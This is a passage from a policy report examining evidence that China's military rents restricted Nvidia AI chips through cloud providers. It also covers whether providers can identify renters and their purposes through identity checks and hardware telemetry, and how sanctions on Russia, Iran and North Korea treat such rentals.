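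| Tsinghua University | Ten or more servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 | Beijing Parallel Technology | Contracted |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four A100 servers | Not given | Unknown | Sought |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three-year account with A100 computing | Not given | Inner Mongolia Tongfang | Contracted |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | Microsoft accounts for OpenAI's models | Not given | Unknown | Sought |
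| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens of OpenAI's models through Microsoft | Not given | Sichuan Xuedong | Contracted |

None of the 11 is a PLA unit. The US government had flagged two of them over security concerns, but one of those cases is weak because Southern University of Science and Technology's computer science department rented the server, while its mechanical and energy engineering department was the one on the Unverified List. Anyone doing business with a listed organization must make extra checks.

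USTC is the more serious case. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in May 2024, a month after the procurement record naming its supplier, for acquiring quantum computing technology that could help the military and for involvement in nuclear programme development. Its Suzhou institute's order was for 4,000 A100s. The Fujian college's tender lists a similar number, but 85,000 yuan would have paid for only a few hours on all of them. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, USTC's 4,000 chips would do about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, half of what Epoch AI estimates it took to train Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. But Reuters reported neither a price nor a rental period, and the institute gave no purpose.

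The rental period matters as much as the number of chips. Southern University of Science and Technology paid about 8.4 yuan, or $1.17, per chip-hour. At that price, Tsinghua's budget would have covered only about a month's rental of 80 chips.

It is also hard to tell where the chips were. VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* reports that the four bodies whose tenders named Amazon dealt with Chinese intermediaries, not with Amazon. An intermediary's Chinese address therefore does not mean the chips were in China. Reuters could not identify the cloud provider behind USTC's order, so those servers may have been in Hefei, where the supplier appears to be based, or in another country.

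Amazon said that it complied with all applicable laws, and Microsoft did not respond. Amazon's account of the Fujian college's order contradicts the tender. The company said that most of the small contract paid for skills training and that the cloud part used no restricted chips. This is the only one of the 11 orders for which the provider described what the customer got.

### A PLA branch that rents inside China

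The clearest case of a military body renting AI chips involves the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force, which handles supplies, transport and medical care. WireScreen found that the force awarded a framework contract worth 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, to Paratera, a listed Chinese company that sells computing time. Under such a contract, the buyer agrees terms in advance and orders what it needs later. The force sends its jobs to chips in a data centre in China.

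Twenty million yuan would pay for a lot of military AI training. *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026), a copy of a Reuters investigation, mentions a 2026 award that priced access to Nvidia's H800 at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that price, the money would buy two million chip-hours, or about 228 chips running for a year. Even on slower A100s, two million chip-hours would be enough to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens about 2,000 times.

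The case counts as a contract rather than confirmed use, because WireScreen's announcement doesn't give the number of hours the force has used or name a task. A logistics force could use the chips to plan supplies for an invasion, but also to read medical scans.

Other evidence of the PLA's interest in renting is thinner. The July 2024 request that McFaul and Bresnick found shows only that the PLA sought a supplier with V100 or A100 chips, not that it rented any. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), the study announced in WireScreen's press release, finds that military buyers increasingly relied on companies that rent out computing. Its summary gives no figure for the increase, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on this finding.

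As WireScreen points out, this kind of rental leaves no shipment for border officials to intercept, but export controls could apply earlier, when someone brings the chips into China. A rule on remote access to chips in Malaysia or Texas would not affect the Paratera contract.

### Northwestern Polytechnical University and Beihang

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an has the best-documented chip rentals of any defence-linked university. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Baptista (2026) reported in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that the university bought and rented Nvidia chips in 2026.

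In October, the management school of a Chinese university on the U.S. Entity List chose a local company to supply two Nvidia H200 chips for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) notes that the award notice does not confirm delivery or the chips' origin, so the notice is evidence only that the purchase was contracted.

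The university also awarded five rental contracts to Chinese companies. Its cybersecurity school awarded two of them in January, for 441,700 and 441,000 yuan. They provided seven months' access to servers with eight H200s each, for fine-tuning AI models and reinforcement learning. If each contract covered one server running continuously, the price was about 10.8 yuan ($1.50) per chip-hour. One server per contract seems likely, because that price is close to the H800 price in the other award.

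These prices help explain why a laboratory would rent. The management school paid about 437,000 yuan for each H200 it bought, almost as much as the cybersecurity school paid to use eight of them for seven months. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, a server with eight H200s could do the 70-billion-parameter adaptation about 140 times in those seven months.

The university also rented A100s and A800s. In April, another of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing that required at least 24 A100s, to simulate structures and fluid flow. Of the university's stated purposes, this is the closest to its work on aircraft and missiles. But such simulations need not involve training an AI model, and engineers run the same kinds for airliners and bridges.

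All five deals count as contracted. Baptista adds that Chinese law requires public procurement agencies to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner. That makes delivery more likely, but none of the published details confirms it.

The records contain little about where the servers were or how the suppliers got the chips. If the H200s were in China in January, they had almost certainly arrived without an American licence, because the policy allowing such licences took effect only in the middle of that month. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) reported in June that the Chinese government had still not approved imports of the chip. Alternatively, the Chinese suppliers may have resold access to servers abroad.

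Bloomberg had reported in June 2026 that at least seven universities supporting China's armed forces and defence industry were seeking H200s. Two of them, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school and its counterpart at Beihang University in Beijing, wanted to rent the chips. Beihang is also one of the Seven Sons. Bloomberg could not tell whether any of the seven had obtained the chips. Baptista's records show that the Northwestern Polytechnical school had gone beyond seeking chips and awarded its two contracts in January.

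The reports on Beihang still show only that it sought to rent chips. NDTV's *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* (2025), another Reuters report, describes a December 2025 tender in which Beihang's cybersecurity school looked for a supplier to rent it H200-level computing. This is probably the same request that Bloomberg found, so the two reports should not count as separate cases.

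Bloomberg found no evidence of export violations and no sign that the universities wanted large numbers of chips. Many asked for a single server with eight GPUs. Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg Economics, called a server of that size "research lab-scale" but said it was enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

The cybersecurity school at Northwestern Polytechnical says that it carries out important national cyber tasks and that many of its graduates join military units. The school could plausibly have used its rented servers for military research, but it could also have used them to train students or produce ordinary papers.

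### How many chips has the military tried to buy?

There is much more evidence about buying chips than about renting them. It cannot prove that anyone rented chips, but it shows whether the PLA wants American ones, which Nvidia has disputed.

WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, and more than 540 named a specific AI chip. The A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA, and 374 companies helped supply them.

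Some of the 177 records may predate the first chip ban, because the A100 came out in 2020, more than two years before it. The New York Times reports that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, had to relist some failed bids, so a record doesn't always mean a purchase, and one attempted purchase could produce several records.

Some of the requests had an obvious military use. In January 2024, a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force sought four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. The request is good evidence of the intended use, but it doesn't show that the unit obtained the servers, and cracking passwords does not involve training a model.

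The records in the WireScreen study do not cover delivery, and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* concludes that they do not indicate whether the restricted items reached the military. John Costello, who wrote the study, therefore overstated the evidence when he told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

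The evidence is better for one of the suppliers, Sitonholy. It was an "elite partner" of Nvidia when it won a contract in 2022 to supply data-processing accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit. In 2024 the Commerce Department sanctioned the company for acquiring American items to support the PLA's modernisation. This suggests that the US government had evidence of Sitonholy's business with the military, though The Wire China could not establish whether the company had fulfilled the 2022 contract.

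CSET's Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to study what it wanted to do with AI, in *China's Military AI Wish List*. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then reviewed a large subset by hand, checking the original Chinese. The requests covered targeting, the detection of ships and submarines, deepfakes and decision support for commanders.

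Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They did not count requests by technique or task because many were too vague or covered several techniques or tasks. Readers cannot easily check the sources because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

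C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in universities' and research institutes' purchase contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The true number is almost certainly higher, because Kondi counted only chips that the documents named. But the count provides little evidence about military use. The four examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* include medical AI, a smart classroom and the remote control of a container terminal, and one of the four was only a tender.

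A few buyers seem to have received their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* cites a Reuters report that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025. Beihang bought a workstation with four in March 2026. Bloomberg also found several blacklisted institutions that said on their own websites that they were using older Nvidia chips, so they had probably received them.

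In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that China was trying to evade export controls to get chips for military AI, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The commission also found that Chinese AI chips still trailed Nvidia's, which would explain the demand.

Nvidia calls it "silly" to think that the Chinese military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and says that China has millions more domestic chips than its military needs. It also told the Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. That is true of frontier models, but a laboratory can train or adapt most military models on a single server. Nvidia's claim that the PLA has alternatives is better supported, since procurement records also contain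 requests for Huawei chips. Nobody has published figures showing how much military work depends on American chips.

### What procurement notices leave out

A notice may not even identify the exact chip. In June 2026, the blacklisted National Supercomputing Center in Jinan chose a supplier for "one batch" of RTX 5090 graphics cards and small DGX Spark computers. Radio Free Asia could not determine how many the centre had ordered, or whether the cards were the restricted version or a weaker one that Nvidia makes for China (*US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products*, 2026).

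In other cases the chip is hidden inside a larger order. WireScreen found that military units often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which makes it look as if they are buying domestic equipment. It is also possible to assume wrongly that a purchase from an Nvidia partner included Nvidia products. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids to supply blacklisted organisations since 2022, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

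Rental notices leave out even more, because a renter receives only a login. To confirm that a rental was delivered, an investigator would need something like an invoice for hours used, the provider's records or a research paper that names the machines. To show military use, the investigator would also have to find out what the customer ran.

The biggest omission is secret work. Probasco and colleagues had only unclassified documents, and the same is presumably true of everyone else who has studied public tenders. The published notices would look the same whether the PLA rented no chips for its secret programmes or a great many.

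### Models from DeepSeek and Alibaba

The military could also benefit from rented chips by adapting a model that a civilian company trained on them. There is strong evidence that the PLA wants Chinese companies' models. A joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites procurement records in which the military looked for servers that could run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system.

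According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), which summarises the House report, the military also explored using DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated internal networks to write software and run AI agents. Other planned uses included medical records and cyber training with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick had quoted the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice by a military unit in Anhui, so both publications may describe the same document. A procurement notice for such a system shows that a unit sought it, but not that the unit has used it, as the news summary's headline suggests.

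The House report also says that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited the Chinese AI developer Zhipu several times, most recently in August 2026. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. Bresnick notes that Zhipu has released a model it trained on Chinese chips, so the visits are also poor evidence of rented Nvidia chips.

Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes three PLA requests for at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits in the 768 gigabytes of memory on eight H20s. The units evidently wanted to run the finished model on their own machines rather than train a new one.

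A senior US State Department official has made claims that go beyond the procurement records. In June 2025 the official told Reuters, on condition of anonymity, that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and was trying to get remote access to American chips through data centres in South-East Asia. The claims are unusual because they connect one company both to the military and to rented chips. But the official published no evidence for them, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions.

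In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against targets in the United States. Alibaba called the claims "completely false". The reported accusations concerned customer data and technical services, so even if true, they do not show that Alibaba used rented chips for the military.

The evidence about rented chips is better for Alibaba than for DeepSeek. According to Tan, Alibaba trains its latest models in South-East Asian data centres, and several PLA requests name Alibaba's Qwen models. But no evidence links the models in those requests to the data centres. The PLA laboratory that wanted to use Qwen-32B in May 2025 may have chosen a version that Alibaba trained on chips in China.

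In June 2024, researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, published a paper describing ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. They built it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If an average record had 500 tokens, one pass through the data would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 20 minutes on a server with eight H200s.

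ChatBIT is one of the few cases in which researchers documented a military model that they had trained, though it was a research prototype and far from a system in service. It was built on Llama, which Meta had trained on its own machines, so no Chinese company had to rent chips to produce the original model. Meta said that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised.

### Has any military rented from a foreign provider?

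Nothing in the public record establishes that a military or its laboratories have rented chips abroad. The PLA's contract with Paratera is for chips in China. Northwestern Polytechnical's suppliers are Chinese, and the location of their servers is unknown. Shenzhen University contracted for access to restricted chips through Amazon, but it is not a military body and did not say what the project was. Bresnick found no indication that American companies were supplying chips to the PLA, but thought third-party distributors probably were.

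The lack of a public record is stronger evidence against a foreign rental if such a rental would be likely to leave one. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the PLA has rented chips abroad. If a rental had a 10 per cent chance of appearing in public records, finding none should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 47 per cent. If it had an 80 per cent chance of appearing, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent.

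The true chance is probably closer to the lower figure. A unit that wanted to hide a foreign rental could order through a private company, and any public notice might name only a Chinese intermediary. The order could also be too small to require a public tender, since the whole 70-billion-parameter adaptation costs about $590.

The PLA's openness about what it wants to buy is some reason to put the chance higher. Probasco and colleagues were struck by how explicitly it asked for sensitive capabilities in public, probably to attract commercial suppliers. A military that openly asks for deepfake systems and restricted Nvidia chips might also have revealed a foreign cloud contract in its notices. If the PLA often rented abroad for unclassified research, analysts who have read thousands of its documents would probably have found at least one clear example, but they could easily have missed occasional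 or secret rentals.

The PLA also has less reason to take that risk while it can rent restricted chips at home. The Paratera contract lets it use American hardware without sending data to a foreign company, and Northwestern Polytechnical's contracts show that Chinese suppliers were offering H200s to a blacklisted university by January 2026. Renting abroad would be more attractive if a laboratory needed a larger cluster or newer chips than Chinese suppliers could offer, but none of the military requests in these records clearly required either.

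## Can a cloud provider tell who is renting and what for?

A cloud provider can usually find out which company signed the contract, but it may not know who controls that company or who will use the chips. It can recognise a very large training run from the number of chips and the length of the rental. It can rarely tell whether a model will have a military use, because training a model to find tanks takes the same arithmetic as training one to find tractors.

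### Checking who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. A provider that runs them records a new customer's name, address and contact details, and finds out who owns or controls it. The provider also checks where the payment comes from and compares the names with official lists such as the Entity List. A careful provider repeats the checks later, because companies change hands and governments add names to the lists.

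Cloud providers have often asked customers for little information about themselves. When the Commerce Department consulted companies in 2021, they said providers had no standard set of questions for new customers, though most required an email address and a means of payment.

The large providers keep detailed records of what each account does. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Amazon's service for running AI models identifies each account and logs its activity, and that Google and OpenAI offer similar logs. The paper distinguishes this logging from full know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A log can show that an account started a job at noon without showing who owns the company that opened the account.

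### Resellers, subsidiaries and front companies

A reseller rents computing from a provider and rents it out again, so the provider's customer is the reseller. In one of the 2024 cases that Reuters found, Shenzhen University got its Amazon account through a company called Yunda Technology. Unless a provider makes its resellers pass on their customers' names, it can check only the company it deals with. If there are two or three resellers in a row, each may know only who it rents from and who it rents to.

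A subsidiary can be a real business with its own staff, bank account and local directors. If it is registered in Singapore, the provider has to trace its ownership to the top to discover that its parent is in Shanghai. This became legally important in November 2026 because, as Morrison Foerster notes, the remote-access rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Ownership can be hard to trace even for a government. US investigators spent more than a year on Megaspeed, trying to establish, among other things, who owned it.

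A front company hides the real customer, but its registration papers may be genuine, so checking them would reveal nothing wrong. Tan points out that anonymous shell companies can conceal their owners, and that virtual private networks can hide where a user is connecting from.

These weaknesses matter less when the customer is large. A provider about to sign a $1.2 billion contract can afford to send lawyers to visit the customer and read its accounts. It will not do that for a $590 job, which is about what it costs to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model.

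### The American proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to check their customers' identities, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal was mainly a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and quickly moved on to new ones.

Each provider would have had to collect at least the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment. It would also have recorded the IP addresses used to access the account, which roughly indicate location. For foreign customers and foreign owners, the provider would have had to verify this information well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. It could have chosen its own verification methods, and BIS decided against requiring national identification numbers.

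BIS defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of a customer, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. A company with many small shareholders may have no one who meets the 25 per cent threshold, so the provider has to judge who exercises substantial control. BIS asked the public what that term should mean.

The proposal would have required American resellers to run their own checks, and American providers to demand the same of foreign resellers. But BIS left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, after companies argued that including them would go beyond the president's order. The proposal also didn't cover a Malaysian company renting out its own chips in Malaysia. It would therefore have done little about the South-East Asian data centres where Chinese companies rented most visibly.

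The proposal would also have required a provider to report to the Commerce Department when it knew that a deal could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyber attacks. BIS planned to set the technical threshold later. The requirement would not have covered a small model that finds warships, even if a navy found it useful.

BIS took comments until 29 April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. By then the part about AI had lost its legal basis, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks could in principle still have gone ahead, because they rested on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

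### Nvidia's conditions for cloud companies

On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), the condition applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the condition was mandatory.

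Such a quota limits how much a provider depends on Chinese customers, but it doesn't require the provider to check what they are doing. If the quota is measured in chips, a provider with 15,000 chips could rent 7,350 to a single Chinese company, more than three times as many as INF Tech used. The provider also has to know which customers are Chinese, and it could misclassify a reseller in Singapore.

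The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports* describes a "white list" of Asian companies that had passed tougher checks by Nvidia. More than half of Nvidia's previous customers there reportedly failed the first review, though they could reapply. Nvidia sent out inspectors and phoned the buyers' customers to find out whether the business was genuine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. Calls and visits can expose companies that exist only on paper, which a form cannot do. But these checks cover who buys the chips, so a genuine cloud company could pass and later rent to a front company.

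By late November, some sellers of Nvidia chips had gone further and refused to supply cloud companies that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report based on two unnamed people (cited in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A complete ban is simpler than a quota, but the provider still needs to know who its customers are.

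### What a provider can see without reading the data

A cloud provider can know a good deal about a customer's job without opening the customer's files. It knows how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long, because it bills for them. It can measure how much data enters and leaves the data centre, how much passes between the machines, and how much electricity they use.

The table compares three imaginary jobs. The first two train small detectors on satellite images, and the third trains a general language model on a cluster the size of INF Tech's. Rent is again $2 per chip-hour.

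| What the provider sees | Detector for farm buildings | Detector for warships | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 H200s | 8 H200s | 2,300 B200s |
| Duration | 3 hours | 3 hours | 90 days |
| Traffic between servers | Almost none | Almost none | Heavy and constant |
| Power drawn by the chips | Up to 5.6 kilowatts | Up to 5.6 kilowatts | Up to about 2.3 megawatts |
| Rent | $48 | $48 | $10 million |

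The language model stands out on every line, while the two detectors look identical.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using such records to audit how much computing each customer gets. For each customer, the provider would calculate:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Billing and allocation records give a provider everything it needs to estimate a job's total computing except utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. A provider that assumes 40 per cent when the true figure is 8 per cent will overstate the total fivefold. An error of that size hardly matters for spotting the biggest jobs, because 90 days on 2,300 B200s is about 38,000 times as much computing as the 70-billion-parameter adaptation.

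Providers would report the totals to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year. This is too slow to stop a 90-day run, which could begin and end between two reports, but it would leave a record for investigators.

Customers are harder to monitor when they use several providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that the audits would probably need a platform for providers to share information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests assuming that a provider's many customers might all be working for one actor, who could divide a job into parts that run at the same time or one after another. Dividing a large training run among distant data centres slows it down, but most military training consists of small, separate jobs, which are much easier to spread out.

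### Recognising a training run

Researchers have also tried to infer the type of job from a chip's physical behaviour. A chip has to correct a model's weights when training it, but not when running it. Applying the corrections moves a lot of data in and out of memory but involves little calculation, so the chip's power use briefly dips, and the method relies on this difference.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, then trained a classifier to distinguish AI training from other work without using the customer's code, data or weights. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time overall, and 43 to 87 per cent of the time on the hardest jobs that were absent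 from its training data and that the researchers had disguised as other work.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current from outside the chip ten million times a second. Five seconds of recording was enough to distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models not used to train the classifier. They also tested four ways of disguising the work, each time training a detector on three and testing it on the fourth. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, and the other 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that looks for a dip in power raised that lower rate to at least 98 per cent.

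These are good results for a laboratory, but Gargiulo and Kulp used a single H200 and models with no more than 21 billion weights. Their probe also has to be attached to the hardware. They think this is worthwhile when the data centre's owner is the suspect, because an owner can falsify a chip's own readings. An honest provider watching a dishonest customer has less reason to distrust those readings. However, Rahman and Tajdari assume that the customer does not control the machine's operating system, and customers who rent a whole server often do.

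Disguising a job also slows it down. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, training lost between 28 and 69 per cent of its speed. With the largest slowdown, the 90-day run in the table would take nearly ten months and cost about $32 million instead of $10 million. The $590 adaptation would cost about $1,900, which is still negligible for a military.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures classifiers use to tell training a model from running one may converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, since the model spends much of its time producing answers and then learns from them.

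### Why a military purpose is harder to recognise

None of these classifiers is designed to identify what a model is for. No obvious physical signal would help, because the purpose depends on what the data represents and what the customer plans to do with the model. If an engineer replaces pictures of farm buildings with same-sized pictures of warships, the chip does the same multiplications on different numbers.

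Military use is even harder to detect if it is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier catches 98.9 per cent of training jobs and wrongly flags about 3 per cent of other jobs. Suppose someone invented a classifier that identified military training jobs equally well. If 10 of a provider's 10,000 training jobs were military, it would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 306 civilian ones. The provider would have to investigate every alarm, and about 97 per cent would be false.

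A provider that read a customer's data would have reason to suspect military use if it found labelled pictures of American destroyers or a missile manual. Public satellite images and general text would not arouse suspicion, though, and an army may adopt a civilian model only after the rental has ended.

A provider learns most about a computing job's purpose from sources outside the job. The customer's name, the contract, an email to support staff or a public tender may reveal it. Identity checks therefore matter more than they first seem to, because a provider that knows its customer is a naval research institute can ask what the job is for, even if it cannot verify the answer.

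### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft learned from journalists how Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency, was using its cloud. Microsoft knew it was serving the Israeli defence ministry. Israel was not under US sanctions or an arms embargo, so the unit did not need a front company.

In May 2025, after employee protests, Microsoft said it had reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines. In August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing a vast collection of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and Israeli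 intelligence. According to The Guardian, Microsoft's Dutch data centres held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July.

Microsoft then hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did not open the customer's files. Microsoft cut off a unit of the ministry from some storage and AI services but kept other contracts, including for cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had by then moved the recordings out of the Netherlands.

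Microsoft had the relevant records all along. An intelligence agency storing thousands of terabytes is unusual, but the volume alone does not show whether the files are phone calls, satellite pictures or backups. Once the journalists offered an explanation, Microsoft could check it against its records without reading the files.

The leaked documents complicate this account, because they indicated that Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit on the security of its part of the cloud. Some employees may have known or guessed more than the company's leaders did, so what Microsoft found may have depended as much on how hard it looked as on what it could see. The case also involved storage and ready-made AI services, not chips rented for training. A provider would probably find it harder to learn what a customer was doing on a rented server, particularly if the customer had hidden its name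 and no insider was talking to the press.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Parts of the industry strongly opposed the 2024 proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on people who value the privacy of sensitive information. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a think tank's view that know-your-customer rules for cloud providers are incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy. In response to earlier comments about European and Californian privacy law, BIS said that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions.

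The privacy objection is strongest for small customers. The proposal covered free trials and some ordinary internet services as well as AI chips, so providers would have had to collect personal details from people who posed no military risk. The objection is much weaker for a company that wants thousands of AI chips, because it has already given its bank similar information. Tan suggests strict checks for organisations on the Entity List and their affiliates, and an audit when any renter passes a certain amount of computing. This would spare most small customers, but it would also miss most specialised military models unless the provider recognised the renter's name.

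Trade secrets are a better argument against inspecting what customers run. An AI company's training data, code and weights may be its most valuable property, and some cloud providers develop competing models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes a compromise for services that run finished models, in which software examines a limited set of activity and keeps a log only when it finds strong signs of a particular misuse. This could work for a specific misuse such as designing a pathogen. "Military use" is too broad for such a filter, since armies also use AI to translate documents and schedule repairs.

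A provider can take physical measurements without reading the data, but these can still reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which other researchers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights. Nine readings a second reveal far less than ten million a second, so a provider that only wants to detect large training runs has good reason to use the coarser method. Chip counts and billing records reveal even less, but may be enough to detect the largest runs.

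## How does the position differ for Russia, Iran and North Korea?

Sanctions on Russia, Iran and North Korea leave less room for renting cloud computing than the rules on China did, because they cover services and payments as well as goods. The United States forbids Americans to supply almost any service to Iran or North Korea, and the EU has banned renting AI computing to Russian companies since November 2025. US sanctions on Russia are looser and do not mention rented processors. The main ways around the sanctions are renting from providers they do not bind, especially in China, and renting through foreign companies that conceal the customer. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a military or laboratory from any of the three states renting AI chips.

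Giving a Chinese laboratory access to restricted chips through the cloud did not violate US regulations in 2024, according to Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud*. If an American company had sold the same access to a state laboratory in Tehran without a licence, it would have broken the law whatever the laboratory wanted the chips for. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most US sanctions, can also fine a company that did not know it was breaking them, whereas the export rules on military uses apply only if somebody knows about the use.

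### US sanctions on Russia

OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services*, signed on 12 June 2024 and in force from 12 September, bars Americans from supplying IT consultancy and design services to anyone in Russia. It also bars them from supplying IT support and cloud services there, but only for software that manages businesses or helps to design and manufacture products.

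In guidance issued with the order, OFAC (2024) defined these cloud services to include delivering such software over the internet. Neither the order nor the definition mentions renting out raw computing power. OFAC gave a cloud subscription for health records software as an example of what American companies could still sell to Russian ones. An American provider could therefore probably have rented chips to an ordinary Russian company without breaking this order.

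Even if the rental itself was lawful, an American engineer who planned a Russian company's training cluster could have broken the order, because OFAC's definition of consultancy includes advice on hardware requirements and on connecting systems.

Other US rules narrow the gap. Americans generally may not deal with anyone whose assets OFAC has blocked, including much of Russia's defence industry. The export rules also forbid Americans to support Russian and Chinese military intelligence. BIS's May 2025 warning about AI training applied to all of Country Group D:5, although it is especially relevant to foreign data centres with Chinese clients, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement*.

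OFAC can also sanction a foreign bank that handles a significant transaction involving Russia's military-industrial base. It defines that base as everyone blocked under its main Russia order and anyone working in Russia's technology, defence, aerospace, construction or manufacturing sectors. A Malaysian bank that processes a Russian missile company's payment for rented chips therefore risks sanctions even if the data centre has no American ties.

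### The EU's ban on computing services

The EU closed the gap for its own providers in its 19th package of sanctions against Russia, which member states adopted on 23 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025). The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2025) adds two bans, one on access to AI models and to platforms for training, fine-tuning and running them, and the other on high-performance computing, including access to GPUs, and quantum computing. Both took effect on 25 November 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

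The bans apply to the Russian government and to every company or other body established in Russia, so a rental can be forbidden without anyone identifying a military use. A German provider, for example, may not rent even one GPU to a Moscow supermarket chain. The bans set no minimum amount of computing, which matters because a small detector can be trained on one chip. They also cover indirect supply, and brokering, technical help and finance for a forbidden rental.

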